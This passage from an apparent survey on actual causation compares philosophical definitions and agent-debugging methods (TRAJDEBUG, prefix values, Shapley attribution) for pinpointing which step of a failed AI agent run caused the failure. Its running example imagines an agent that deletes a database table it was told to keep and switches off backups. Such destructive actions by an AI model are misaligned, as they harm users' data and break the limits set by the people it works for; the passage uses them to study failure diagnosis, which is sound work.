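NESS also counts some actions as causes that made no real difference. Suppose an agent has settled on deleting a table and at step 5 chooses between two tools, the command line and a web console, either of which would do the job. Let T5 = 1 if it chooses the command line, L = 1 if the command line deletes the table, and W = 1 if the console does:

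- L = T5
- W = not T5
- F = L or W

The agent chooses the command line. That choice guarantees L = 1, which guarantees F = 1, so the choice is a NESS cause of the failure. But choosing the console would have been a NESS cause of the same failure.

Philosophers call such cases switches, after Hall's example of an engineer who sends a train down the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. According to Beckers and Vennekens, most people deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. The Halpern-Pearl definitions count it as a cause, because the arrival depends on the switch if one holds the other track empty. Halpern and Pearl defended that verdict in 2005 by pointing out that a track might malfunction. Calling the tool choice a cause doesn't help a developer, because an agent that learned to prefer the console would still lose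 the table.

A principle that Beckers and Vennekens share with the philosopher Sartorio excludes the tool choice. If an action caused an outcome, then leaving the action out would not have caused the same outcome. Their definition of an actual cause has two parts:

- the action produced the failure in the actual run;
- the absence of the action would not have produced the failure in the run without it.

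They also prove that a failure depends on an action exactly when the action produced the failure and its absence would have produced a success. Their definition of a cause keeps the first condition but weakens the second, requiring only that the action's absence would not itself have helped produce the failure.

In the early preemption variant, where the agent decides at step 6 to cancel the scheduled job and drop the table by hand, the loss follows whether or not the agent makes that decision, so Beckers and Vennekens treat the decision as a switch. They argue that early preemption and switches have the same structure, and that people judge cases differently because some backups are more reliable than others, as a railway track that rarely breaks is more reliable than a boy with a rock who may miss. If the scheduled job might have failed, they leave its success undetermined in the model,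 and the decision at step 6 then counts as a cause. The drop command at step 7 is a cause either way, because the agent had already cancelled the job and the loss now depended on the command.

### Using the time of each event

Beckers and Vennekens define production by adding a time to each event in the model. An action directly produces an effect if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the effect, and every member of the set was in place by the time the effect occurred. Longer chains consist of such links. The model they favour for Suzy and Billy has a variable for each rock's arriving at the bottle's location. For the deletion case, it becomes:

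- R7 = B7 (the drop command executes)
- R10 = A3 (the scheduled job executes)
- G = R7 or R10 (the table is gone)
- F = G

The table was gone at step 7, and the job executed at step 10, too late to produce anything, so step 7 is a producer and step 3 is not. Leaving out the command would not have helped to produce the loss, because in these equations the job does not depend on the command being absent. Step 7 therefore meets both parts of the definition. Both errors in the report case also meet them, since both were in the file before the checker rejected it.

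The variable G is necessary. The checker returned its result at step 12, after both the command and the job had executed, so a model that connected R7 and R10 directly to that result would make step 3 a producer too.

In the report case, as with time-stamped outcomes, a variable for whether the draft contains an error would wrongly make the date error look preempted. The modeller therefore has to make the rejection depend on the delivered file.

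Lee and Bareinboim list preemption among the cases that Beckers and Vennekens get wrong. They apply the definition without times and use a model like the one with D7 and D10, in which the job deletes the table only if the command has not. In that model, leaving out the command at step 7 helps to bring about the deletion at step 10. Because the absence of the command would also produce the failure, step 7 fails the second part of the definition. Nothing in the run then counts as a cause of the failure.

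Beckers and Vennekens had already objected to that kind of model. They call it a conceptual error to put Suzy's hit into the equation for Billy's, since his throw and its flight have nothing to do with her, so the criticism is not quite fair to their account. But their objection is less convincing for software than for rocks. A database checks whether a table exists before deleting it and logs an error if it doesn't, so a definition that fails when the model includes this dependence is fragile.

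Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, changed the definition to deal with preemption. According to Lee and Bareinboim, the new version disqualifies an action as a cause only if its absence would produce the failure along the same path. Without the drop command, the scheduled job would produce the failure along a different path, so step 7 is a cause even in the model with D7 and D10. But the tool choice also becomes a cause again, because the console is a different path from the command line. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), Beckers proposed that causation is dependence in a simplified model that ignores the backup process. If one ignores the scheduled job, the loss depends on the drop command. Lee and Bareinboim show that this version also counts a switch as a cause.

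### Taking the result out of the model

Another test is based on the idea that a cause makes its effect happen, and it doesn't depend on whether the failure would disappear without the action. Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, start with the equations and a list of what happened in the run, and erase entries until the equations and the remaining entries no longer determine whether the run failed. They then add the candidate action. The action is a cause only if the failure now follows, and still follows no matter which variables one forces to take their actual values.

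In the deletion case, we erase everything except the fact that the job deleted nothing, which leaves open whether the run failed or succeeded. If we then add the drop command, the equations imply a deletion at step 7 and a failure. Nothing that actually happened interferes with this, so step 7 is a cause.

To test step 3, we erase the whole list and add the scheduled job. The failure follows, because either the job deletes the table or something has already deleted it. But if we force D10 to its actual value of 0, the failure no longer follows, because the command might not have been issued. Scheduling the job leads to failure only through a deletion that never took place, so step 3 is not a cause.

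In the report case, if one erases everything and then adds either error, the rejection follows, so each error is a cause. Andreas and Günther also count the pair as a cause, which seems natural to them in the case where two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment.

In the model of the tool choice, the equations guarantee the loss whatever the agent does, so no erasure would leave the outcome open. Nothing in that model, including the choice, therefore caused the loss. Critics reply that no real switch is so simple, because each track has to be in working order. Andreas and Günther therefore also require that no partly erased list leaves the outcome open and then guarantees the failure once one adds the absence of the action.

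That condition makes early preemption unstable. In the simple model, the decision at step 6 to cancel the job and drop the table by hand is a cause. Suppose we add a variable for whether the agent has permission to drop tables. The equations then match Andreas and Günther's realistic switch exactly. If we know only that the agent scheduled the job, we can't tell whether the table will be deleted, because the agent might have cancelled the job and then lacked permission to drop the table. If we also know that the agent never decided to cancel the job, the failure follows. So the decision stops being a cause, although the run is the same and the agent had permission all along. Adding the permission variable does not affect step 7 in the original deletion case, because there the job deletes the table whenever the command does not.

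### Requiring every link to be a cause

Lee and Bareinboim wrote *Productive Actual Causation* as technical report R-142 of Columbia University's Causal AI Lab, dated May 2026. They set out to classify preemption, overdetermination and switches correctly with one definition, without adding times or rankings of normality to the model. An action is a cause if three conditions hold:

- **Dependence.** The failure disappears if one changes the action and sets certain other variables to chosen values. One may set only variables that changing the action would leave as they were, and no part of the combined change may be enough to remove the failure.
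- **Production.** Some path leads from the action to the failure on which every intermediate variable changes and is itself a cause of the failure.
- **Asymmetry.** The alternative to the action does not meet the dependence and production conditions for the same failure.

For step 7, changing B7 to 0 changes D7 and D10 but not A3, so A3 is the variable one may set. The table survives if both the command and the job are removed, but removing only one would not save it. The path runs through D7, which changes from 1 to 0 and passes the same test. Asymmetry holds because, in a run without the command, the failure does not depend on the command's absence. Putting the command back would only delete the table sooner. Step 7 is therefore a cause, and showing this does not require imagining a job that finds a table and fails to delete it.

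For step 3, the failure also disappears if both actions are removed. But the only path from A3 goes through D10, which was 0 in the actual run and would still be 0 if the agent had never scheduled the job. No influence passed along that path, so the production condition fails and step 3 is not a cause.

In the report case, one tests the currency error by correcting both the currency and the dates. The report then passes, though neither correction would have been enough alone. The currency error acts directly on the rejection, so there are no intermediate variables to check. Correcting the currency does not help cause a rejection, so asymmetry holds. Step 4 is therefore a cause, and so is step 9 by the same reasoning. The tool choice fails the test because changing T5 changes both L and W, leaving no other variable that one could set to save the table.

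| Definition | Deletion case | Report case | Is the tool choice a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NESS, link by link | step 7 | steps 4 and 9 | yes |
| Beckers and Vennekens, with times | step 7 | steps 4 and 9 | no |
| Beckers and Vennekens, with D7 and D10 | neither step | steps 4 and 9 | no |
| Beckers (2020) | step 7 | steps 4 and 9 | yes |
| Andreas and Günther | step 7 | steps 4 and 9, and the pair | no |
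| Lee and Bareinboim | step 7 | steps 4 and 9 | no |

The definitions give similar verdicts on the two worked cases and differ mainly on rerouting. Lee and Bareinboim accept that their verdicts depend on the model. They, too, treat early preemption as a switch if the backup withdraws automatically. They argue that one can recover the usual verdict by specifying, as part of the outcome, which process brought it about.

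Their example of two clients who write to the same file is close to what agents do. If the server keeps the first version, only the first client caused the final content, and if it keeps the last, only the last client did. If it merges the two, both did. But if the outcome variable records only that the file exists, both clients are causes under all three policies. The same would be true of an agent that writes one wrong price into a field at step 3 and a different wrong price at step 7. If the outcome is recorded only as pass or fail, both steps are causes, but if the final price is recorded, only step 7 is.

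The definition also takes fairly little computation when each variable has few direct causes and paths are short. On random models with 20 variables and at most three direct causes each, Lee and Bareinboim's program had a median running time of less than a second. Their implementations of the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition and the two earlier production-based definitions exceeded a ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. The advantage shrinks as the number of direct causes grows, which is a problem for agents because almost every earlier step in a run may be a direct cause of the next one.

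### An agent that never ran a backup

Production is a natural idea for actions that do something. It is less natural when the fault lies in what an agent failed to do. Suppose that in the deletion case the agent could have run a backup at step 2, and that the system would then have restored the table whichever process had deleted it. With K2 = 1 if the agent runs the backup, the last equation becomes:

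- F = (D7 or D10) and not K2

The agent never ran a backup. Running one would have saved the table, while correcting only step 3 or only step 7 would not have, so the missing backup is the only but-for cause in the run. But no process led from it to the loss of the table. Hall's notion of production connects only events that occurred, so it does not count the missing backup as a cause.

The same difficulty arises when an agent disables something that would have prevented the failure, for example by switching off the backups before dropping a table. Hall argued in 2004 that such actions cause the failure in the sense that it depends on them, but not in the sense that they produce it.

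That answer has a problem, which Hall noticed. Suppose that in a model the data are lost if the agent drops the table and has switched off the backups. Switching them off then counts as a producer of the loss. Now suppose a more detailed model includes an automatic restore that follows every drop unless the backups are off, so that the data are lost if the agent drops the table and no restore occurs. The chain from switching off the backups to the loss now passes through the restore, which did not occur, so switching them off no longer counts as a producer, even though the run is the same. Hall concluded that production depends on the level of detail, and by 2007 he had given up the view that there are two concepts of causation.

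Beckers and Vennekens avoid the problem by letting absences serve as links. The missing backup and the deletion at step 7 then belong to a set that is sufficient for the loss. The set would not be sufficient without the missing backup, so the missing backup produced the loss. Andreas and Günther also treat absences this way, as do Lee and Bareinboim. Under all three definitions, the causes of the failure are step 7 and the missing backup, and step 3 is still excluded. This result seems right, but it greatly stretches the idea of a process from one event to another.

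It also counts too many omissions as causes. The database administrator did not run a backup either, and neither did anyone else with access. Lee and Bareinboim accept every such omission as a structural cause and use a separate ranking of what is normal or required to pick out the ones that matter. For an agent, the task instructions may supply that ranking. If they required a database backup before any changes, the omission at step 2 was an error like any other.

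Absences also raise the bodyguard problem again, in which a bodyguard adds an antidote to coffee that nobody has poisoned. This case has the same equations as the report case, and Andreas and Günther concede that their account cannot distinguish the two. Beckers and Vennekens appeal to timing. The assassin decided against the poison first, so the coffee was already safe when the bodyguard added the antidote. But this works only if the events happened in that order. If the bodyguard had added the antidote before the assassin changed his mind, the same rule would make the antidote the cause of the victim's survival and the assassin's restraint the preempted alternative.

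### TRAJDEBUG and the terminal footprint

People who debug agents face roughly the same question, because most errors in a failed run do not produce the failure. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, annotated 50 failed runs, found 381 errors (7.6 per run), and labelled one error in each run as critical. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 205. Another 104 persisted until the end, and 22 were never repaired but had no effect, as when an agent miscounts its search results and never uses the count.

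Their method uses a language model to sort errors by what became of them. It works in three stages:

1. The model goes through the run and notes each mismatch between what the agent did or claimed and something it should have respected, such as an instruction or an earlier observation. It has to quote both sides of the mismatch.
2. It groups mismatches that violate the same thing into a single error, then classifies the error by whether the agent resolved it and whether it left a "terminal footprint".
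3. It chooses, from the errors that left a footprint, the one whose first step best explains the failure.

An error leaves a footprint if it made an irreversible change, if later steps or the final state still reflect it, or if the agent used more than half of the run before resolving it. The method drops errors that the agent resolved quickly and unresolved errors that left no trace. This is similar to asking whether a process ran from the error to the failure, but the evidence comes from a language model's reading of the log rather than from rerunning the agent.

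Qi and colleagues compared the chosen step with human labels on seven sets of runs. TRAJDEBUG matched the label in 34.1% of cases on average, against 31.3% for the best model they prompted directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gain was larger on their 86 long coding runs, which average about 120 steps, where TRAJDEBUG reached 24.4% and the best prompted models 17.4%. On the hand-built logs in Who&When, it reached 22.4%, below Claude Opus 4.6 at 27.6%. When Qi and colleagues turned the diagnoses into advice and let agents retry the same tasks, success improved by 10.8% on average. This suggests the diagnoses are useful, though advice can help without identifying the step that produced the failure.

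TRAJDEBUG would probably not exclude step 3 of the deletion case. Scheduling the job and issuing the drop command both violate the instruction to keep the table, so the second stage would group them into one error. That error would survive the filter because it made an irreversible change, and its first step is step 3. If the model treated the two actions as separate errors, the filter might still retain step 3, because the final state lacks the table that step 3 was meant to delete. To exclude step 3, the model would have to take account of the message at step 10 that the job had found nothing, and infer that the job had not deleted the table.

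A method would not be penalised for this mistake when scored against the labels. Qi and colleagues use the definition behind Who&When, which assumes that the rest of the run goes correctly after a correction. Under that definition, step 3 is the earliest decisive error. An annotator who applied it strictly would label the preempted step as critical, and a method that traced the deletion to step 7 would be marked wrong.

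In the report case, the wrong currency and the wrong dates violate separate requirements and would remain separate errors. Both are visible in the final document, so both leave a footprint. The filter handles this correctly, but the last stage must still return a single step.

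## Accounts that ask where the chance of success was lost

Most production accounts name step 7 in the deletion case, because the drop command destroyed the table. But if the agent was never going to cancel the job it had scheduled at step 3, the run had no chance of success after that step, so some researchers would name step 3 instead. This approach needs no theory of processes, and researchers can apply it by restarting an agent from different points and counting how often it succeeds.

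### Prefix values and value drops

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, give the idea a precise form. Their definitions, in slightly simpler notation, are:

- prefix value V(t) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the point after step t, with the steps it has left
- value drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)
- responsibility share of step t = value drop at step t / V(0)
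- point of no return = the first step after which V stays close to 0 until the end

V(0) is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and V is 0 at the end of a failed run, so the drops add up to V(0) and the shares add up to 1. Suppose an agent normally solves a task 80% of the time. If V falls from 0.8 to 0.6 at step 4 and to 0 at step 9, the shares are 25% and 75%. An action that improves the agent's chances has a negative share.

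Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step, whereas Zhang and colleagues use that term for the earliest step whose correction rescues the run.

A log does not contain V, the chance of success from a given point in the run, so it has to be estimated. Shen and colleagues rebuild the environment as it was after step t, let the agent continue many times with fresh random draws, and count the successes. They certify a point of no return only if the upper confidence bound on V is at most 0.15 at that point and every later one, because a few failures in a row prove little.

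In a deterministic environment, the drop at a step measures how much worse the agent's action was than its average behaviour at that point. In reinforcement learning, this difference with the sign reversed is called the action's advantage. If the environment is also random, the drop includes bad luck, so a sensible command that happens to time out can lower V as much as a foolish one.

### Drawing a step again

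*Causal Agent Replay* measures nearly the same quantity with a different method. The tool keeps the recorded actions before step k, resamples the action at step k from the same model, and lets the agent choose every later action. The effect of step k is how much this lowers the probability of failure.

Harmless early steps can show large effects under this procedure, because resampling them also resamples the later step where the agent went wrong. The paper addresses this with a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. After that step, resampling no longer rescues the run.

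Redrawing step k and everything after it is the same as continuing from the point after step k − 1. On a failed run, the effect of step k is therefore V(k − 1), provided that both methods give the agent the same budget. The latest step with a non-zero effect is the one at which V reaches 0 and stays there, so with exact estimates the point of commitment and the point of no return are the same step.

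### The deletion case with the ranking reversed

The following figures are a worked example, not a measurement. They come from applying these definitions to the deletion case.

Suppose the agent makes the step 3 error with probability 0.3 and the step 7 error with probability 0.4, whenever it reaches those steps. The two choices are independent, and the agent never cancels a job or restores a table. It succeeds only if it avoids both errors, so V(0) = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

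| Step | V before the step | V after the step | Value drop | Probability of failure if the agent redraws the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Redrawing step 1, which is harmless, has the same effect as redrawing step 3. The point-of-commitment rule solves this problem. It selects step 3, because redrawing step 7 changes nothing. Prefix values give the same answer, with a responsibility share of 1 for step 3 and 0 for step 7. The Halpern-Pearl definitions rank these two steps in the opposite order, since they count step 7 as a cause and exclude step 3.

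The disagreement disappears, as it does with reruns after a single correction, if the agent drops the table first, at step 3, and schedules the pointless job at step 7. With the same error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, V again falls from 0.42 to 0 at step 3, and step 3 is also the cause under the Halpern-Pearl definitions.

| Run | First error | Second error | Step with the whole value drop | Halpern-Pearl verdict (2015) |
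|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion case | schedules the job | drops the table | first | second |
| Deletion case, order swapped | drops the table | schedules the job | first | first |
| Report case | wrong currency | wrong dates | first | both together |

If the error rates are the same, the value curve is identical in all three runs, so the agreement in the second row is a coincidence of timing. In the report case, the currency error gets all the responsibility and the date error gets none, which violates Lewis's requirement of equal treatment.

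Value drops work better when both errors were needed for the failure. Suppose the agent switches off the backups at step 2 with probability 0.3 and drops a table at step 5 with probability 0.4, and the data are lost only if it does both. V then falls from 0.88 to 0.6 at step 2 and from 0.6 to 0 at step 5, so the two actions receive about 32% and 68% of the responsibility.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. One adds the players in every possible order, notes how much each changes the payoff on joining, and averages the results. In *Causal Agent Replay*, the players are steps and the payoff is the probability of failure when a chosen set of steps keeps its recorded actions and the agent redraws the rest. For the deletion case:

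- with neither step kept, failure has probability 0.58;
- with only step 3 kept, it has probability 1;
- with only step 7 kept, it has probability 1;
- with both kept, it has probability 1.

Whichever step joins first adds 0.42, and the other adds nothing. Each step comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a value of (0.42 + 0) / 2 = 0.21. The two values add up to 0.42, the whole difference between the recorded run and a fresh attempt. They are equal despite the different error rates because keeping either error guarantees failure.

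The paper introduces Shapley values to handle joint causes. When a failure needs two errors, keeping one makes the other look fully responsible, while redrawing one makes the other look almost irrelevant. Averaging over the orders gives a fair, even split. When the errors are redundant, the effect is reversed, and keeping one makes the other look irrelevant. The average is still an even split. This suits the report case, but in the deletion case it gives the preempted step as much responsibility as the step that deleted the table.

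The evidence that the tool works comes from two small synthetic models with known answers. In a three-step model with one pivotal step, the point-of-commitment rule found that step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect. In a model where failure required two errors, the Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the steps with those errors and about 0 for a third step. The estimates added up to 0.909, and the true total was 0.91. Neither model contained redundant errors, so these tests don't show whether the tool can handle late preemption or overdetermination.

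Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, also point out that the paper neither reports how often replayed actions match the originals nor compares a restored run with the live one. The paper itself excludes real tools with side effects and warns that language-model judges add noise to the outcome.

The paper also acknowledges that the effect of a step includes whatever the agent happens to do differently afterwards. Reusing the same random draws in both versions of the run could isolate the step's direct effect, though the paper describes this as hard when the versions diverge. In the deletion case, reusing the draws would also remove the effect of step 3. The agent would draw the drop command again at step 7, and neither step would make a difference, just as under the but-for test.

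### Two other ways of dividing responsibility

In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible for the broken bottle, even though this is a case of preemption. Halpern's 2015 definition uses a contingency in which Billy throws and his rock misses an intact bottle. They object to it because nobody chose that miss, and they want to compare only what the people involved could have done instead. Neither child could have saved the bottle alone, so responsibility falls on the pair, and a Shapley value divides it between them.

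They support this with two assassins who shoot the same person, each unaware of the other. One bullet may physically arrive first, but they think both assassins are morally and legally responsible. The example is persuasive about blame for attempted murder but less so about causing a death, and the tort rule for fires treats only the first fire to arrive as a cause. The assassin example also applies poorly to a single run, where the same agent took both actions and the developer wants to know what each one did.

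Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, split the credit differently, using a method for training agents by reinforcement learning. They replace a set of recorded actions with draws from a baseline policy (a standard way of behaving) and measure how the result changes. The other actions stay as recorded until the agent's state differs from the recorded one, after which the agent draws new actions.

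That rule matters in the deletion case. Let success be worth 1, let failure be worth 0, and use the agent's own behaviour as the baseline:

| Actions replaced | Expected result | Recorded result minus expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Step 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps 3 and 7 | 0.42 | −0.42 |

Replacing step 3 can remove the job, which changes the state and makes the agent choose again at step 7. The Shapley values are then −0.42 for step 3 and 0 for step 7. *Causal Agent Replay* instead keeps a retained step the same even when an earlier step changes, so it gives the two steps equal values.

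Li and colleagues claim that actions receive credit if and only if they cause the outcome. If the Halpern-Pearl verdict is right, the deletion case contradicts both parts of the claim, because the preempting step receives no blame and the preempted step receives all of it. The claim is safer if "cause" means a contribution relative to the baseline, but credit then depends heavily on which baseline is used. In their experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Nearly all of its 13 steps received similar credit when measured against random behaviour, but the steps after the door received almost none when measured against a policy that already took the right route.

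### Why more replays do not help

The deletion case and the report case have the same outcome table, and a method that also knows the order of the actions and how likely each error was still cannot tell them apart. Consider any measure that assigns a score to each of two actions using only:

- the result of the run for every combination of the two actions;
- the actions that the agent took;
- the order in which it took them;
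- the probability of each error.

Such a measure must give step 3 the same score as step 4, and step 7 the same score as step 9, if the error rates are 0.3 and 0.4 in both cases. The outcome tables are the same, and the agent made both errors in both runs, in the same order and with the same probabilities, so the measure has identical inputs.

No such measure can single out step 7 in the deletion case and also give the two report errors equal weight, because a measure that gives more weight to the second action in one case also does so in the other.

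In these cases, prefix values, the effects of redrawing a step, and both kinds of Shapley value above are measures of this type. Each is an average of results from the outcome table, weighted by the agent's error rates. More replays make the average more precise but add no information about how the missing table disappeared. The proof does not cover the Halpern-Pearl definitions, or the degree of responsibility based on them, because they use D10, the variable for whether the job deleted anything.

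The time-stamped outcomes discussed earlier also avoid this problem. If success means that the table still exists after step 8, its probability is 0.6 at the start and remains 0.6 after step 3, because the job is not due until step 10. The probability falls to 0 at step 7, so the drop command now accounts for the whole loss.

### Causes that lower the chance of their effects

Theories that define causes by probability face the same difficulty, as in Lewis's example of two unreliable bombs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, Billy's throw raises the probability of a broken bottle from 50% to 95%, but his rock misses and Suzy's hits. Jonathan Schaffer calls an event like Billy's throw a fizzler. Scheduling the job at step 3 is also a fizzler, because it made failure certain but then contributed nothing to the failure that occurred.

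A cause can also make its effect less likely. In another version, Billy plans to throw only if Suzy does not, and sticks to the plan 90% of the time. Suzy throws and her rock breaks the bottle, even though her throw lowered the probability of a broken bottle from 81% to 54.5% by making Billy, the more accurate thrower, unlikely to throw.

An agent could do the same by cancelling a job that reliably deletes tables and choosing instead a command that works half the time. That decision would raise V, and its responsibility share would be negative. If the command then worked, the plan that deleted the table would appear on the value curve as a partial recovery.

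The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time* describes a 1991 proposal by Ellery Eells that is close to a value curve. Eells compared the probability of an effect just before an event with its probability just after. On his account, if the probability rises and stays higher until the effect occurs, the effect happened because of the event. If it falls and only gradually rises again, the effect happened despite the event. By this test, the run in the deletion case failed because of step 3, where the probability of failure rose from 0.58 to 1 and stayed there.

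However, Eells also held fixed the other independent causes, including later ones. If we hold the drop command fixed, it was already certain before step 3 that the run would fail. The same is true of step 7 if we hold the job fixed. On this stricter reading, neither action raised the probability of failure, so Eells's theory helps no more than the but-for test.

Igal Kvart's theory gives a better result by using later events as evidence. In the encyclopedia's simplified version, an action is a cause if it raises the probability of the effect, given some later event, and nothing cancels that increase except events that the action caused. Scheduling the job in step 3 raised the probability of failure, but once the agent had dropped the table, the run would fail with or without the job. Step 3 did not cause the agent to drop the table, so it is not a cause of the failure.

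For step 7, the relevant later event is that the job deleted nothing at step 10. Given that fact, the run fails if the agent issued the command and succeeds if it did not, so step 7 is a cause. This requires the job to have some small chance of failing to delete a table it finds, because otherwise the probability for the case without the command is undefined. Kvart's theory uses the same fact as the Halpern-Pearl definitions, D10 = 0. A value curve leaves it out because each prefix value depends only on what happened up to that point. In the report case, neither error is a cause under Kvart's theory, because each makes the other irrelevant.

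### What real value curves look like

Shen and colleagues measured value curves on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to check whether agents have fixed issues in real software. An agent using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B attempted every task eight times, with at most 100 steps per attempt. It solved 77 tasks on every attempt and 28 on none. The researchers took their failed runs from the 21 tasks with between two and six successes, where the agent had a real chance of success that it could lose.

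They kept a run only if re-executing its commands reproduced the recorded observations, which left 47 failed runs. They restarted the agent 15,576 times to measure these runs, or about 331 times per run. They then repeated the study on 60 failed runs from a weaker agent based on Qwen3.5-9B.

Four OpenAI models also read each log and marked the earliest mistake, or reported none. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent just before and just after the marked steps to see whether its chance of success had fallen.

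| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs measured | 47 | 60 |
| Judges' answers | 188 | 240 |
| Answers that named the decisive step | 7 | 14 |
| Marked steps with no drop in V | 66% | 63% |
| Runs with a sudden loss | 17 | 20 |
| Runs with a gradual loss | 30 | 40 |

A loss counts as sudden if one step accounts for at least half of all the drops in the run. In one sudden case, an agent working on the plotting library matplotlib had found the right class to change. At step 6 it ran a harmless file search because it had decided that the fault was elsewhere. Nine of 32 restarts from before that step succeeded, and none of 32 from after it did. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth marked a test at step 49.

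The judges rarely marked the place where the agent's chances fell, but the steps they marked may still have done harm. Of the 162 steps the judges marked on the first agent's runs, 43 came after the certified point of no return, when V could fall little further, if at all. Step 7 of the deletion case would be one of these steps. A judge who marked it would have found the action that deleted the table, but the study would have counted the answer as late, with no drop in V.

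The decisive step is hard to locate. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the curves they had measured, it recovered the exact step in only 28% of repetitions. Some of the judges' apparent misses may therefore be cases where the procedure identified the wrong step. The finding that most marked steps showed no drop in the chance of success doesn't depend on locating the decisive step, but it rests on as few as 16 restarts on each side, so a small drop could have been missed.

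The step budget also affects the curves. An agent that restarts at step 80 has only 20 steps left, and 31% of all restarts ended because the agent ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues gave the agent a full budget at each restart on ten runs, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six of them. For the weaker agent, it moved later in all ten. Part of a late drop can therefore come from the agent running out of steps, even if it made no new error.

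### Restarting an agent and explaining its failure

A value curve is well suited to deciding when to abandon a run. In the deletion case, the agent has no chance of success after step 3, but a fresh attempt succeeds 42% of the time if enough steps remain. Waiting for the drop command before restarting would waste four steps.

Shen and colleagues tested this use by restarting each run at the first point where a fresh attempt with the remaining steps was worth at least 0.10 more than continuing. They calculated that this would raise expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step a judge had marked would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the judges also found mistakes in runs that were going to succeed. The calculation assumes that a controller using the curve never interrupts such a run.

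They also ran 240 real restarts at the points chosen from the curves. These succeeded 39% of the time, less than the predicted 45% but well above the estimated 26% for continuing. This is good evidence that a value curve can improve restart decisions for the first agent. The gain was smaller for the weaker agent, whose fresh attempts usually fail too.

The same curve is a poor explanation of how the table disappeared, because it assigns all the responsibility to a job that deleted nothing. A developer who relied on it might not fix the drop command, which would be a mistake even if they cared only about future success. Eliminating the step 3 error would raise the agent's success rate from 0.42 to 0.6, but eliminating the step 7 error would raise the rate to 0.7, because that error is more common.

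Shen and colleagues can reply that they define V relative to one agent and its budget because a controller needs the step at which that agent lost the task, and that they never set out to explain the deletion. The agent had no chance of success left by step 7, so reporting a loss there would mislead the controller.

A defender can add that the step 7 error does lower V in other runs. In 70% of runs the agent avoids the first error and reaches step 7 with V at 0.6, so dropping the table lowers V by 0.6. In the other 30% it doesn't change V. The average drop when the agent makes the step 7 error is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, the same as for the step 3 error. Training on many runs would discourage both errors, even though the curve for this run shows a drop for only one.

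This is a strong defence of value drops as a training signal, but it concedes that one curve cannot explain one failure. The verdict on a single run also depends on things that the agent might have done and did not do. Suppose that after step 7 the agent has a probability r of noticing a scheduled job and cancelling it in time. The values become:

- V(0) = 0.42 + 0.18r
- V after the step 3 error = 0.6r
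- V after both errors = 0

The chance of success drops by 0.42(1 − r) at step 3 and by 0.6r at step 7. The drop is larger at step 3 if r is below about 0.41, and larger at step 7 if r is above that. If the agent always cancels such jobs (r = 1), the chance doesn't drop at step 3, and all the responsibility moves to step 7. Yet the log could be the same in every case, with a drop command that deletes the table at step 7 and a job that finds nothing at step 10.

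## Whether a later action counts when it responded to an earlier one

The deletion case assumes that the agent drops the table at step 7 whatever it did at step 3. That is a strong assumption, because the agent can normally see at step 7 that it has scheduled a job. If the drop command was partly a response to the job, the two errors are not independent, and the accounts of causation disagree in a new way.

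### Errors that prompt further errors

Language models tend to make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with number values and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. When they replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones, accuracy at the 100th turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, and removing earlier turns from the context reduced it in models that do not reason first. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. The new errors also resembled the old ones in structure.

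Neither experiment included runs with two sufficient errors, but both cast doubt on independence as a general assumption. At the opposite extreme, the agent drops the table at step 7 only if it scheduled the job at step 3. This adds the equation B7 = A3 to the model and leaves the other equations unchanged.

| Account | Drop command independent of the job | Drop command prompted by the job |
|---|---|---|
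| But-for test | neither step | step 3 |
| Lewis's chains of dependence | neither step | step 3 |
| Halpern-Pearl (2015), with D10 | step 7 | step 3 and step 7 |
| Production, using the NESS test | step 7 | step 3 and step 7 |
| Largest value drop | step 3 | step 3 |

Correcting step 3 now removes both the job and the command, so step 3 is a but-for cause. Step 7 is still a cause under the Halpern-Pearl and production accounts, because its command deleted the table regardless of what prompted it.

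### The assassin who would have tried again

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that a definition of causation should take account of why an agent acted. In their first example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner. His policy is to poison it unless it already contains poison. He poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. With P1 and P2 for poisoning at each chance, the equations are:

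- P2 = not P1
- F = P1 or P2

This is early preemption, since the first poisoning stops the second before it starts. The backup is the assassin's own later choice.

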